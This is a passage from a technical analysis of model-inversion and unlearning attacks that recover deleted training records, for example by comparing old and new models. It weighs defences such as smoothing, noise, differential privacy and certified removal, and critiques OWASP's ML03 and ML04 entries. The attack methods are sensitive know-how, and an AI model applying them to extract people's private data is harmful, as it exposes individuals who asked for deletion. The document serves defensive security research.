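Attackers raised their success rate against NegLS, which had looked like an excellent defence, more than sixfold by using its own loss function. These rates come from a second classifier and probably include false positives, but the images did improve. Their distance from the real photographs, measured in the features of a separate face network, fell from 1.217 to 0.796, about the same as for an undefended model under the standard attack (0.806). On CelebA, the best attack succeeded more often against MID (78.1%) than against the undefended network (69.5%), although MID had reduced accuracy by four points.

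Torp and colleagues argue that these defences don't work in the way their designers proposed. BiDO is supposed to lower a dependence measure, but its hidden layers scored about 73.7 on it, slightly above the 71.7 to 72.7 of an undefended network. When the team changed the penalty's weight so that the measure fell below 10 in three of the four layers, the attack succeeded slightly more often, at 81.5% instead of 78.0%.

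Their explanation is that the defences push a network towards faint patterns that help to identify a person but that people can't make out. An attacker who reconstructs these patterns doesn't get a recognisable face. However, adversarial examples exploit the same patterns, so the defences make a network more vulnerable to them. Changing each pixel by at most 0.0005 of its range, about an eighth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, cut the accuracy of a TL-DMI network from 91.1% to zero. An undefended network still scored 89.9%.

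AT-AT, which Torp and colleagues designed to test this explanation, trains a network to follow the invisible patterns. It is the only method in the table that withstood the adapted attacks, but Smith and colleagues call it a research tool rather than a practical defence because it sacrifices robustness by design. On a face recogniser that controls a door, it would reduce the risk to employees' privacy but increase the risk that an intruder could pass for an employee. It is not yet known whether any practical defence can avoid this trade-off.

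Neither team tested unlearned models. Such a defence might hide the residue of a deleted class from an attacker, but it would not remove it. It would also make inversion less useful to a provider checking its own unlearning.

### Returning less information

A service can also withhold or alter its confidence scores. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* describes a method that distorts the scores to mislead the attacker but never changes the top label, so the model loses no accuracy. This doesn't affect an attacker who uses only labels. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the label-only boundary attack on 100 of the 1,000 people a face recogniser can identify, and it succeeded for 73% of them.

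The study compared three ways of protecting the labels. In randomised response, the service sometimes returns a random wrong label. This left the attack's success rate at 71%, with 95.4% accuracy. In randomised smoothing, the service adds noise to 100 copies of the submitted image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. This cut the attack's success rate to 21%, with 98.4% accuracy. DP-SGD clips each example's gradient to a maximum size and adds noise during training. It left the attack's success rate at 44% with 97.3% accuracy, and reached 17% only when accuracy fell to 61.7%, whereas smoothing reached 17% with 95.0% accuracy.

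Smoothing works because the boundary attack relies on small changes that alter the label, and the vote keeps the label constant in a region around each image. But every answer requires 100 runs of the model. The undefended model made no mistakes on the photographs in this test, so smoothing may reduce accuracy more on harder ones. Jin and colleagues also used the attack's recommended settings, and the NegLS results show how much an attacker can gain by adapting.

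An attacker could avoid the problem by training a copy of the model on the labels and inverting the copy. Jin and colleagues found that smoothing hindered such copying, at least partly because it made the original model less accurate.

### Disguising the update

A two-model attacker uses the difference between the old and new models, so a provider can try to obscure that difference before releasing the new one. In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, Hu and colleagues tested three such defences after approximate unlearning of a single CIFAR-10 image. The provider clipped the gradient used for unlearning and added noise to it, pruned the least important parameters, or trained the unlearned model further on 100 other images. The table shows the average perceptual distance between the reconstructed and deleted images, where higher means better protection, and the model's accuracy as a share of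 its accuracy without the defence.

| Defence | Setting | Perceptual distance | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.001 | 0.45 | 99% |
| Noise | 0.005 | 0.49 | 93% |
| Noise | 0.007 | 0.47 | 86% |
| Pruning | 70% of parameters | 0.45 | 96% |
| Pruning | 80% of parameters | 0.48 | 83% |
| Pruning | 90% of parameters | 0.56 | 59% |
| Further training | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.50 | 117% |
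| Further training | Learning rate 0.005 | 0.56 | 106% |
| Further training | Learning rate 0.01 | 0.57 | 71% |

Hu and colleagues treat a reconstruction as too blurred to be useful once its distance reaches 0.5. (They write at one point that a lower distance means a harder attack, but a higher distance does.) Adding noise never raised the distance to 0.5, and pruning did so only at a loss of two fifths of the model's accuracy. They also concede that clipping the gradient may weaken the unlearning itself.

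They conclude that all three defences greatly reduce the model's usefulness, but in their own results, further training reached the threshold at two learning rates while improving the model. The model probably improved because it had made only one pass over its private data, so a fully trained model might gain nothing. Still, a little ordinary training after each deletion, which mixes other images' gradients into the difference, appears to reduce usefulness the least of the three.

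In federated learning, the server sees every client's updates, so the clients have to disguise them. Zhou and Zhu tested two defences against their attack, FUIA. Each client either sets its smallest gradients to zero in every round (gradient pruning) or adds random noise to its gradients. Without a defence, the shared model's accuracy was 84.10%. Zhou and Zhu recommend pruning 20% of the gradients, which lowered accuracy to 72.27%, or adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.003, which lowered it to 76.43%. These accuracies come from their table, but their text gives 70% and 71%, so accuracy may have fallen further. At the recommended settings, the reconstructions lost most of their important features. Zhou and Zhu also say that the defences make unlearning less effective, but they report no measurement of this.

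Because FUIA uses updates from before the deletion, clients must protect every round of training, including rounds with no deletion request. Protecting a few deleted images therefore lowers the whole system's accuracy by 8 to 12 points.

A provider can also change the parameters without changing what the model computes. *WARP* proposes one such defence, weight teleportation. In many networks, for example, doubling all the weights into a hidden unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves every prediction the same. An attacker who subtracts one set of parameters from the other finds large differences that have nothing to do with the deleted record. But an attacker who suspects this rescaling can cancel it by multiplying the weights into each unit by the weights out of it. Rescaling also does nothing against attacks that compare scores.

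Some existing defences mix several training samples together. *UnlearnShield*, which proposes its own defence, notes that this is incompatible with deleting a single image.

### Choosing what to release

Deleting records in batches weakened several of the two-model attacks, but it does not guarantee protection. A batch may contain only one genuine request in a quiet month, and an attacker who supplied the other records can subtract their effects. Deleting records during a regular retraining that also adds new data hides the deletions better, because the attacker is less likely to know everything that changed.

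A fixed release date, such as the first of each month, also makes it harder to link a new version to one person's request. But the old model, which still contains the person's data, stays in service until then. The GDPR requires deletion without undue delay, so a provider can't wait indefinitely for a batch to fill.

Withholding old versions of the model denies attackers one of the two versions they need to compare. The provider has to destroy backups of the old parameters, logs of the old model's answers and, if it uses SISA training, every saved state that included the deleted record. This works best when outsiders could only query the model and few saved its answers. It doesn't help against a federated server or anyone who has already downloaded the old parameters.

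### A guarantee that covers both models

Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about one record, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets of the same size that differ in a single record. A training procedure *M* is *ε*-private if, for all such *D* and *D*′ and every set *S* of possible models,

Pr(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*)

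A common looser version, which *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) also sets out, adds a small constant *δ* to the right-hand side.

Suppose a provider uses such a procedure to train its first model on a record *x* and the other records, *R*. It then deletes *x* and retrains from scratch on *R* alone, with fresh randomness. If *T* is the retraining procedure, the probability of releasing model *a* and then model *b* is

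Pr(*M*(*R* and *x*) = *a*) × Pr(*T*(*R*) = *b*)

Only the first factor depends on *x*, and replacing *x* with another record multiplies or divides that factor by at most exp(*ε*). The pair of models is therefore *ε*-private for the deleted record, even if the second model has no privacy protection.

Adding random noise does not protect deleted data if the provider reuses the same random numbers. Suppose a hospital publishes the total of its nurses' salaries plus a random €3,000, then deletes one nurse's salary and publishes the new total with the same €3,000 added. Anyone can subtract the second figure from the first to get the deleted salary exactly.

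To see what *ε* means in practice, imagine an attacker who knows all of *R* and has narrowed *x* down to 100 equally likely records. Each of the 99 wrong candidates would have led to the released pair of models with at least exp(−*ε*) times the probability of the right one. The attacker therefore names the right record with a probability of at most

1 / (1 + 99 exp(−*ε*))

When *ε* is 0, this is 1%, the same as guessing. It rises to 2.7% when *ε* is 1, 17% when *ε* is 3, and 97% when *ε* is 8. With an *ε* of 8, the guarantee is too weak to rule out an attack that is nearly always right, but the 97% is not a measured success rate, and such an attack may not exist.

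Jin and colleagues' DP-SGD models had *ε* values between about 3 million and 115 million. At these values, the formula gives a limit indistinguishable from 100%, so only the experiments support whatever protection the models showed. Jin and colleagues note that training even a moderately sized network with a small *ε* can make it too inaccurate to use.

The differential privacy guarantee applies to each record rather than each person. If someone has fifty photographs in the training data, an *ε* of 0.1 per photograph can add up to 5 for that person. The guarantee also hides which record the provider deleted, but not that a deletion took place.

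Differential privacy protects individual training records, which is the protection someone who has deleted one photograph needs. *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization* argues that it is a poor defence against inversion. That criticism is fair if the aim is to hide what a class looks like, because a model can learn a face from many photographs without depending much on any of them.

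### Unlearning that uses the deleted record

The argument for the pair of models often fails with approximate unlearning, because the deleted record is used to compute the unlearned model. With the edit that Hu and colleagues attacked, subtracting the original model from the unlearned one would reveal the record's gradient, even if the original model alone revealed nothing about it.

The edit therefore needs its own privacy guarantee. If the first model is *ε*₁-private, and the edit is *ε*₂-private for the deleted record for any first model, the two models together are (*ε*₁ + *ε*₂)-private. An edit that uses only the first model and the retain set, such as fine-tuning on *R*, adds no privacy loss beyond *ε*₁, but it may not remove the record's influence.

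A provider could leave its first model unchanged after a deletion request if that model is private enough. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) points out that a differentially private model already satisfies the standard for unlearning any single record without an update, so an attacker has no second model to compare with the first. For *k* deleted records the guarantee weakens to *kε*, so this defence works only for a small *ε* and few requests.

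### What certified removal promises

Certified removal is approximate unlearning with a proof that the new model is close in distribution to the retrained reference. *Shape of Memory* (2026) describes a method by Guo and colleagues that removes a record's influence in a single Newton step and uses noise to mask any remaining error. In the notation used earlier for linear classifiers, the step is

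*b*₂ = *b*₁ + *H*⁻¹*g*

where *g* is the deleted record's gradient and *H* the Hessian for the retained records.

The certificate limits every attack that uses only *b*₂, but not attacks that use both models. An attacker who has both can multiply their difference by *H* to recover *g*, as after ordinary retraining. Noise protects *g* only if the provider adds it during the removal step. Noise added only while training the first model is present in both models, so subtracting one from the other cancels it.

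This gap is part of the definition. Cohen and colleagues point out the same gap in every definition that full retraining satisfies, including Guo and colleagues' certified removal.

According to *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, certified unlearning can need less noise than differential privacy because it has to match retraining only on the particular retain set, whereas differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) proposes adjusting the noise to the record, with less noise for records that have little influence. An attacker who could tell how much noise the provider had added might then be able to infer how unusual the record was.

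Even this reduced noise can badly damage a large network. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) examines unlearning by noisy fine-tuning, which adds noise at every step. In a network with millions of parameters, many receive more noise than useful update. Accuracy often drops sharply when unlearning begins, and later training doesn't fully restore it. The proposed remedy divides the parameters into blocks and spreads the same total noise across the blocks and over time.

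*Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) tests long series of deletion requests, each removing all of one writer's data. Two differentially private learners stayed below 70% accuracy when *ε* was set to 0.25, 1 or 4 for each request. In a different test, the certified method averaged about 87% over the requests. Because the settings differed, the gap is only a rough guide to how much differential privacy reduces accuracy.

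That test also varied the noise in the initial training. More noise lowered the first model's accuracy from 88.4% to 78.8% and did not help with later requests, so the method adds none. This is reasonable if the only aim is to resemble a retrained model, but it leaves both the first model and the pair without a differential privacy guarantee.

### Protecting the people who stay

A deleted record is used to train only the model released before the deletion, while the records of people who stay are used to train both that model and its replacement. If the provider trains each model with an *ε*-private procedure and fresh randomness, the guarantee for the people who stay weakens to 2*ε* after one deletion. If the provider releases a new model after every deletion, it weakens to (*k* + 1)*ε* after *k* deletions. With an *ε* of 0.1, thirty deletions bring the total to 3.1.

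Kaplan and colleagues show how to slow this growth for sums and other linear statistics. Their definition combines exact unlearning with privacy across the whole sequence of releases. Under this definition, adding a record and deleting it are separate operations, so the privacy parameter for hiding that someone was ever in the data is 2*ε*.

For sums, an established technique assigns noise to blocks of time that cover one release, two releases, four releases and so on. Each published sum includes the noise from the blocks that together cover the time so far. Any two sums differ in at least one block, so subtracting one from the other never cancels all the noise. If the noise in one block would give a single release a guarantee of *ε*₀, the guarantee for *T* releases is 2(log₂ *T* + 1)*ε*₀. For 1,024 releases this is 22*ε*₀, compared with 1,024*ε*₀ if the service added fresh noise each time,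 and no published sum contains noise from more than 11 blocks.

Kaplan and colleagues obtain similar results for histograms and for some clustering methods, but combining privacy with deletion can reduce accuracy. A private algorithm that counts distinct values can be very accurate on easy data. If its output must also be as though deleted records had never existed, its error on easy data must be as large as in the worst case.

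Cohen and colleagues propose a weaker requirement for services that can't tolerate noise. Under it, an attacker who requests deletions should learn nothing about the remaining records beyond what the first release and the deleted values already reveal. Exact sums and public message boards meet this requirement because removing one entry exposes only that entry. The requirement does not protect the person whose record is deleted.

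## What OWASP's ML03 entry says and which of these attacks it covers

OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top 10 sorts attacks on machine learning systems into ten categories. It is intended for developers, application security specialists, and the engineers who build and run such systems. OWASP (2023) issued it as version 0.3, with Shain Singh, Sagar Bhure and Rob van der Veer as lead authors. In July 2026, OWASP's website still marked the list as a draft and warned that it was changing frequently.

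| Entry | Category | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| ML01 | Input manipulation | Alters an input to mislead the model |
| ML02 | Data poisoning | Corrupts the training data so that the model misbehaves |
| ML03 | Model inversion | Reverse-engineers the model to get information from it |
| ML04 | Membership inference | Finds out whether a record was in the training data |
| ML05 | Model theft | Gets hold of the model's parameters |
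| ML06 | AI supply chain attacks | Tampers with a library, model or dataset that the system relies on |
| ML07 | Transfer learning attack | Trains a model on one task, then fine-tunes it on another so that it misbehaves |
| ML08 | Model skewing | Shifts the distribution of the training data, for example with false feedback |
| ML09 | Output integrity attack | Changes the model's output before it reaches the user |
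| ML10 | Model poisoning | Changes the model's parameters so that it misbehaves |

### The ML03 entry

The entry is less than two pages long and defines model inversion in one sentence, as an attack in which the attacker "reverse-engineers the model to extract information from it". The definition doesn't specify what kind of information. The term "training data" does not appear in the entry, although exposing training data is the usual reason to worry about inversion. The risk table refers instead to sensitive information about "the input data", which could mean the training records or an image someone has just submitted.

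OWASP recommends five controls.

| Control | What OWASP suggests |
|---|---|
| Access control | Require authentication, encryption or other security for access to the model or its predictions |
| Input validation | Check the format, range and consistency of inputs before the model processes them |
| Model transparency | Log all inputs and outputs, explain predictions, or let users inspect the model's internal representations |
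| Regular monitoring | Track the distribution of inputs and outputs, compare predictions with the truth, or watch performance over time |
| Model retraining | Retrain regularly, adding new data and correcting inaccurate predictions |

The risk table also gives scores, including 4 for exploitability, 2 for detectability and 4 for technical impact. OWASP says these are only a sample for the scenario and that the actual risk depends on the system. The table describes an attacker who submits an image and analyses the response, so the scores apply to the entry's face recognition example, not to inversion in general.

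A higher score also means more risk for exploitability but less risk for detectability. OWASP gives easy attacks a 5 for exploitability, and it gives attacks that are hard to notice a 1 or 2 for detectability. Averaging the scores would therefore make an attack look less serious because it was harder to notice.

OWASP is right not to give all inversion attacks one score. In the 2015 face experiments, attacks took from seconds to an estimated several weeks, depending on the model and the attacker's access. Difficulty also varies after a deletion, because retraining usually hides a deleted image in a deep network but not a deleted record in a linear regression.

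### Two examples that are not inversion

In the entry's first example, an attacker trains a face recognition model and uses it to "invert" the predictions of a company's model. The attacker submits images of people and recovers their names, addresses or social security numbers from the predictions.

This attacker uses a face recogniser for its intended purpose, which is to identify a person from their face. Model inversion does the reverse and recovers a face from a name. Letting strangers identify people this way may be a serious privacy problem, but it reveals nothing about the photographs in the training data.

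A face classifier also doesn't need to store anyone's address or social security number. It returns a label, such as "employee 212", and a confidence score. If the service then looks up employee 212 in a staff database and returns the whole record, the leak is in the service. The employer can remove the address by deleting a row from the database, without changing the model. The helicopter pilot's salary had become one of a model's parameters, so deleting a database row would not have removed it from the model.

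Part of the example resembles a real attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute for the target model and inverts the substitute. That attack produces a likeness of a person, not a social security number. OWASP could correct the example by reversing it, so that the attacker starts with an employee's name and reconstructs a picture of the employee's face.

In the other example, an advertiser wants bots to click on advertisements, but the advertising platform uses a model to detect bots. The advertiser trains a similar model and uses it to make the bots look like human users. The advertiser neither seeks nor obtains information about the platform's training data.

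This is evasion, which the OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* defines as crafting an input to mislead an AI system into doing its task incorrectly. The Top 10 already covers evasion under ML01. One ML01 example is nearly the same attack, in which an attacker disguises network traffic to get past an intrusion detector.

Evasion and inversion are easy to confuse because they can use the same kind of search. Someone inverting a face recogniser changes an image to raise the score for "employee 212", and the advertiser changes a bot's behaviour to raise the score for "human". But the advertiser only needs the bot to pass as human, and its behaviour doesn't have to resemble that of any real person in the training data.

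Torp and colleagues found that several defences against inversion make a network easier to fool. A provider that treated evasion as a form of inversion might therefore install one of these defences and make its bot detector easier to evade.

### Whether the controls help after a deletion

Suppose an employer follows all five of OWASP's recommendations, then deletes a former employee's photographs and retrains its face recogniser without them.

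Access control helps most, because it can stop outsiders from querying either version of the model or downloading the parameters. But it is less useful against the people most likely to have both versions, such as cloud operators and engineers with access to backups, because they can log in.

Input validation works only against crude searches, such as some black-box attacks that submit images that look like noise, which a service could reject. Attacks that use an image generator submit plausible faces in the right format and range. An attacker who wants to know whether the employer deleted a certain photograph submits that photograph, which is also a valid input. Validation doesn't stop an attacker who has the model's parameters either, because that attacker doesn't need to submit anything to the service.

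Monitoring could catch a search that takes tens of thousands of queries, but not one that takes only two queries. Comparing the model's predictions with the truth would not reveal an inversion attack, because the predictions stay correct during the attack.

Under transparency, OWASP lists one useful measure, logging, and two that can help an attacker. Some explanations of an image classifier show how strongly each pixel affects the score, which is close to the gradient that an inversion attack uses. For a photograph from the 2015 study, an attacker who can only query the model needs about 20,600 queries to estimate one gradient, but would need only one query if the service returned the gradient as an explanation.

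Exposing internal representations is also risky. Feng and colleagues rebuilt blurred but recognisable images from a network's features, so anyone who can inspect the features of somebody else's photograph may be able to reconstruct it. OWASP is more careful in its AI Exchange, where the *General controls* include DISCRETE, which means minimising access to technical details that could help attackers. Organisations have to weigh this against the need for transparency, a trade-off that ML03 does not mention.

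Logging also creates a problem after a deletion, because the employer's log still contains the old model's answers, which a thief could compare with the new model's. Under ML05, OWASP recommends regular backups of the training data so that an organisation can recover from a theft, but a backup from before the deletion still contains the former employee's photographs. An employer that follows both entries therefore has to clean its logs and backups after every deletion. Neither entry includes this step.

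OWASP's advice to retrain the model is the closest it comes to unlearning. The entry says the aim is to prevent leaked information "from becoming outdated", which would help the attacker. OWASP presumably meant that retraining makes the leaked information outdated. Even then the benefit is doubtful, because a reconstructed face stays accurate for years, and a model retrained on the same people will reveal much the same faces.

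Retraining helps someone whose data should be deleted only if the provider leaves that data out, which OWASP doesn't specify. An attacker can then compare the new model with the old one. OWASP's advice to add new data might help by accident, because the difference between the two models would also reflect the additions.

Differential privacy, the one defence with a mathematical guarantee for both models together, is missing from ML03. OWASP recommends it under ML04 and ML07.

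### Membership inference in ML04

ML04 has a more basic fault than ML03. OWASP defines membership inference as manipulating a model's training data so that the model exposes sensitive information, which describes a kind of data poisoning. In the attacks by Shokri and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, the attacker doesn't change the target model's training data and only examines the model's outputs.

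The entry's example is closer to the usual meaning, but it is also confused. An attacker gets financial records from a financial organisation, trains a model on them, and queries that model to find out whether a certain person's record was in the training data. Someone who already has the records could look the person up. OWASP may have had shadow models in mind, but an attacker who trains those still has to query the organisation's own model, and the example leaves out that step.

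Two of the entry's controls, regularisation and differential privacy, are sound because both reduce how closely a model fits individual records. The advice to shuffle the training data is weak because neural network training normally takes examples in random order already. Reducing the training set could make the problem worse. With 19 colleagues instead of 199, the better-paid nurse in the salary model would have raised the shared parameter by €500 instead of €50, making her presence easier to detect.

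### The case for a short, broad entry

Keeping the ML03 entry short and broad makes sense. Its readers have to decide which risks to check, and they can restrict access to a model without knowing whether an attacker would get a blurred average or an exact photograph. Researchers also disagree about what "model inversion" covers, so a narrow definition would have left out work that many of them call inversion.

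A broad definition can also cover future attacks. The OWASP AI Exchange defines inversion more precisely, as reconstructing part of the training set by optimising an input to maximise signs of confidence in the model's output. This fits the 2015 face attack well, but not the method of Haim and colleagues, who recovered training images from an equation about the parameters, or any of the attacks that compare two models. ML03's phrase "extract information" covers them all, including several published after 2023.

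But the phrase excludes almost nothing. It covers copying a model's parameters, which OWASP calls model theft, and learning that a record was in the training data, which OWASP calls membership inference. Readers therefore need the examples to tell the categories apart, but one of ML03's examples belongs under ML01 and the other describes the normal use of a face recogniser. The broad wording is defensible but the examples are not, and OWASP could replace them without lengthening the entry.

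### How other classifications divide the attacks

Rob van der Veer, one of the list's lead authors, also founded the OWASP AI Exchange, a more detailed guide to AI security. The Exchange covers model inversion and membership inference in a single entry, which links to both ML03 and ML04. It defines membership inference in the usual way, which ML04 does not.

The Exchange's controls are also more specific than those in ML03. To detect an inversion attack, a provider can look for a series of slightly different inputs that produce steadily rising confidence. Hiding or rounding confidence scores makes the attack harder, although the Exchange says this does not fully prevent attacks that use only labels. Rate limits slow the attacker down. The Exchange estimates that inversion takes thousands of queries when the attacker knows nothing about the model, and that 10,000 queries at one a minute would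 take about a week.

Rate limits are much less effective against an attacker who can query both the old and new models. The attacker can check whether a provider has deleted a record by sending it once to each model. If the service returns exact predictions, the attacker can recover all 20 coefficients of a linear regression with 20 well-chosen queries. At one query a minute, copying both versions would take 40 minutes.

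The Exchange also recommends small models, because they have less room to store individual records. It prefers linear models and naive Bayes classifiers to neural networks and decision trees. This is reasonable advice for a single model, but linear models are the easiest to attack after a deletion, as Bertran and colleagues showed with their reconstructions.

Another of the Exchange's measures can undo a deletion. A provider that suspects an attack may restore an earlier version of the model. If that version predates a deletion, it was trained on the deleted record, and anyone who saved the newer model's answers can now compare them with the restored model's.

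*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists four privacy attacks on predictive models: model extraction, reconstruction, membership inference and property inference (learning a fact about the training data as a whole). It discusses model inversion under reconstruction rather than listing it separately, and says that inversion produces images similar to the training images but cannot directly recover them.

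The OWASP AI Exchange, by contrast, treats "model inversion" and "data reconstruction" as synonyms. The evidence on class inversion supports NIST's distinction, since an attack can produce a good likeness of someone without reproducing any training photograph. The distinction is especially useful when a provider has to make a model unlearn a single photograph rather than all of a person's data.

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The Exchange links its joint entry to two of them, AML.T0024.001, "Invert AI Model", and AML.T0024.000, "Infer Training Data Membership". Both belong to the group "Exfiltration via AI Inference API". An inference API is the interface through which other programs query a model, so the group's name describes attacks that use queries, but not one in which someone downloads two versions of a model and subtracts one set of parameters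 from the other.

OWASP's separate list for language-model applications includes LLM02:2026, Sensitive Information Disclosure. The entry's title describes a result rather than a method, so it can apply to a leaked medical record however the attacker obtained it. The Exchange links LLM02 both to inversion and to its own entry on sensitive data in a model's output.

### Where five attacks belong

Taken literally, OWASP's definition in ML03 covers every attack in the table below. If model inversion means only inferring or reconstructing inputs that are in the training data or typical of it, the category clearly includes only two of the five attacks, inverting an unlearned model and reconstructing a record from two models. The table entries show the closest match in each classification, judging by the definitions and titles.

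| Attack | OWASP lists | OWASP AI Exchange | NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting an unlearned model | ML03 | Model inversion | Reconstruction |
| Reconstructing a deleted record from two models | ML03 | Model inversion, in part | Reconstruction |
| Inferring which class the provider deleted | ML03, loosely | No close match | Property inference |
| Using two models to check whether a record was deleted | ML04, by its title | Membership inference | Membership inference |
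| Extracting forgotten text | LLM02:2026 | Sensitive data in model output | Data extraction |

Inverting an unlearned model is the easiest of these attacks to classify under ML03, because the attacker does to that model what the 2015 team did to an ordinary one. Classifying the attack this way doesn't establish whether the unlearning failed, which still requires comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one.

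Reconstructing a record from two versions of a model fits ML03 if "the model" can mean both versions. It fits only half of the Exchange's definition, because the attacker reconstructs part of the training set but uses the difference between the models instead of maximising one model's confidence. NIST's term, "reconstruction", fits better because it doesn't specify a method.

The attack on deleted classes is harder to classify. Zheng and colleagues used inversion, but they learned a fact about the dataset instead of recovering an input. Property inference is the closest match, because which classes a dataset contains is a property of the whole dataset.

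Chen and colleagues' attack, which compares two models to detect a deletion, fits ML04's title but not its definition, because the attacker does not manipulate the training data. The attacker learns not only that a record was in the old training data, as in ordinary membership inference, but also that the provider has since removed it. For a patient who asked a clinic to delete her record, the request itself may be sensitive.

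Leaks of forgotten text belong under LLM02 because the model generates the text as ordinary output. The attack by Au and colleagues, which recovers forgotten questions from a model's refusals, is closer to ML03.

For memorised text, the OWASP AI Exchange suggests recitation checks, which compare long strings in a model's output with an index of the training data. To delete text completely, the provider must also remove it from the index, and the check can then no longer recognise it.

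### Unlearning as a source of leaks

OWASP does not mention unlearning in ML03 or ML04, and the OWASP AI Exchange does not mention it in its joint entry on inversion and membership inference. The index of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues has no category for it either. They define unlearning only as a way to remove data or unwanted abilities, and NIST's online glossary repeats their definition. The definition does not suggest that unlearning could expose the records it removes.

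The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Privacy* describes retraining without a deleted user's data as good practice, and calls for deletion and retraining when someone withdraws consent. This advice is stronger than anything in ML03, and a provider that follows it achieves exact unlearning. But *AI Privacy* does not warn that someone who has the old model could then recover the deleted record by comparing the old and retrained models.

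The general advice on data minimisation could give a provider false reassurance. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends updating training sets when an organisation deletes the source data, and says that data nobody collects or retains "cannot be leaked, reconstructed, or inferred from the system". But a model trained on a record may still be in use, or exist as a download or backup, after the record is deleted. The warfarin study also showed that an attacker can infer something about people whose data was never in the training set.

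The Exchange does include a defence that covers both models, differential privacy, but only indirectly. Its controls for inversion refer to a group of measures for limiting sensitive data, and one of these, obfuscating training data, includes differential privacy. Nothing there explains why this defence matters more once a provider starts deleting records.

The gap could extend beyond OWASP's guides because, as of October 2025, the Exchange had contributed substantial material to two AI security standards then in development, the international ISO/IEC 27090 and the European prEN 18282. Even an entry as short as ML03 has room for the missing warning that the old model, its backups and its logged answers can still reveal a deleted record, so the provider should protect or destroy them as it would the record itself.
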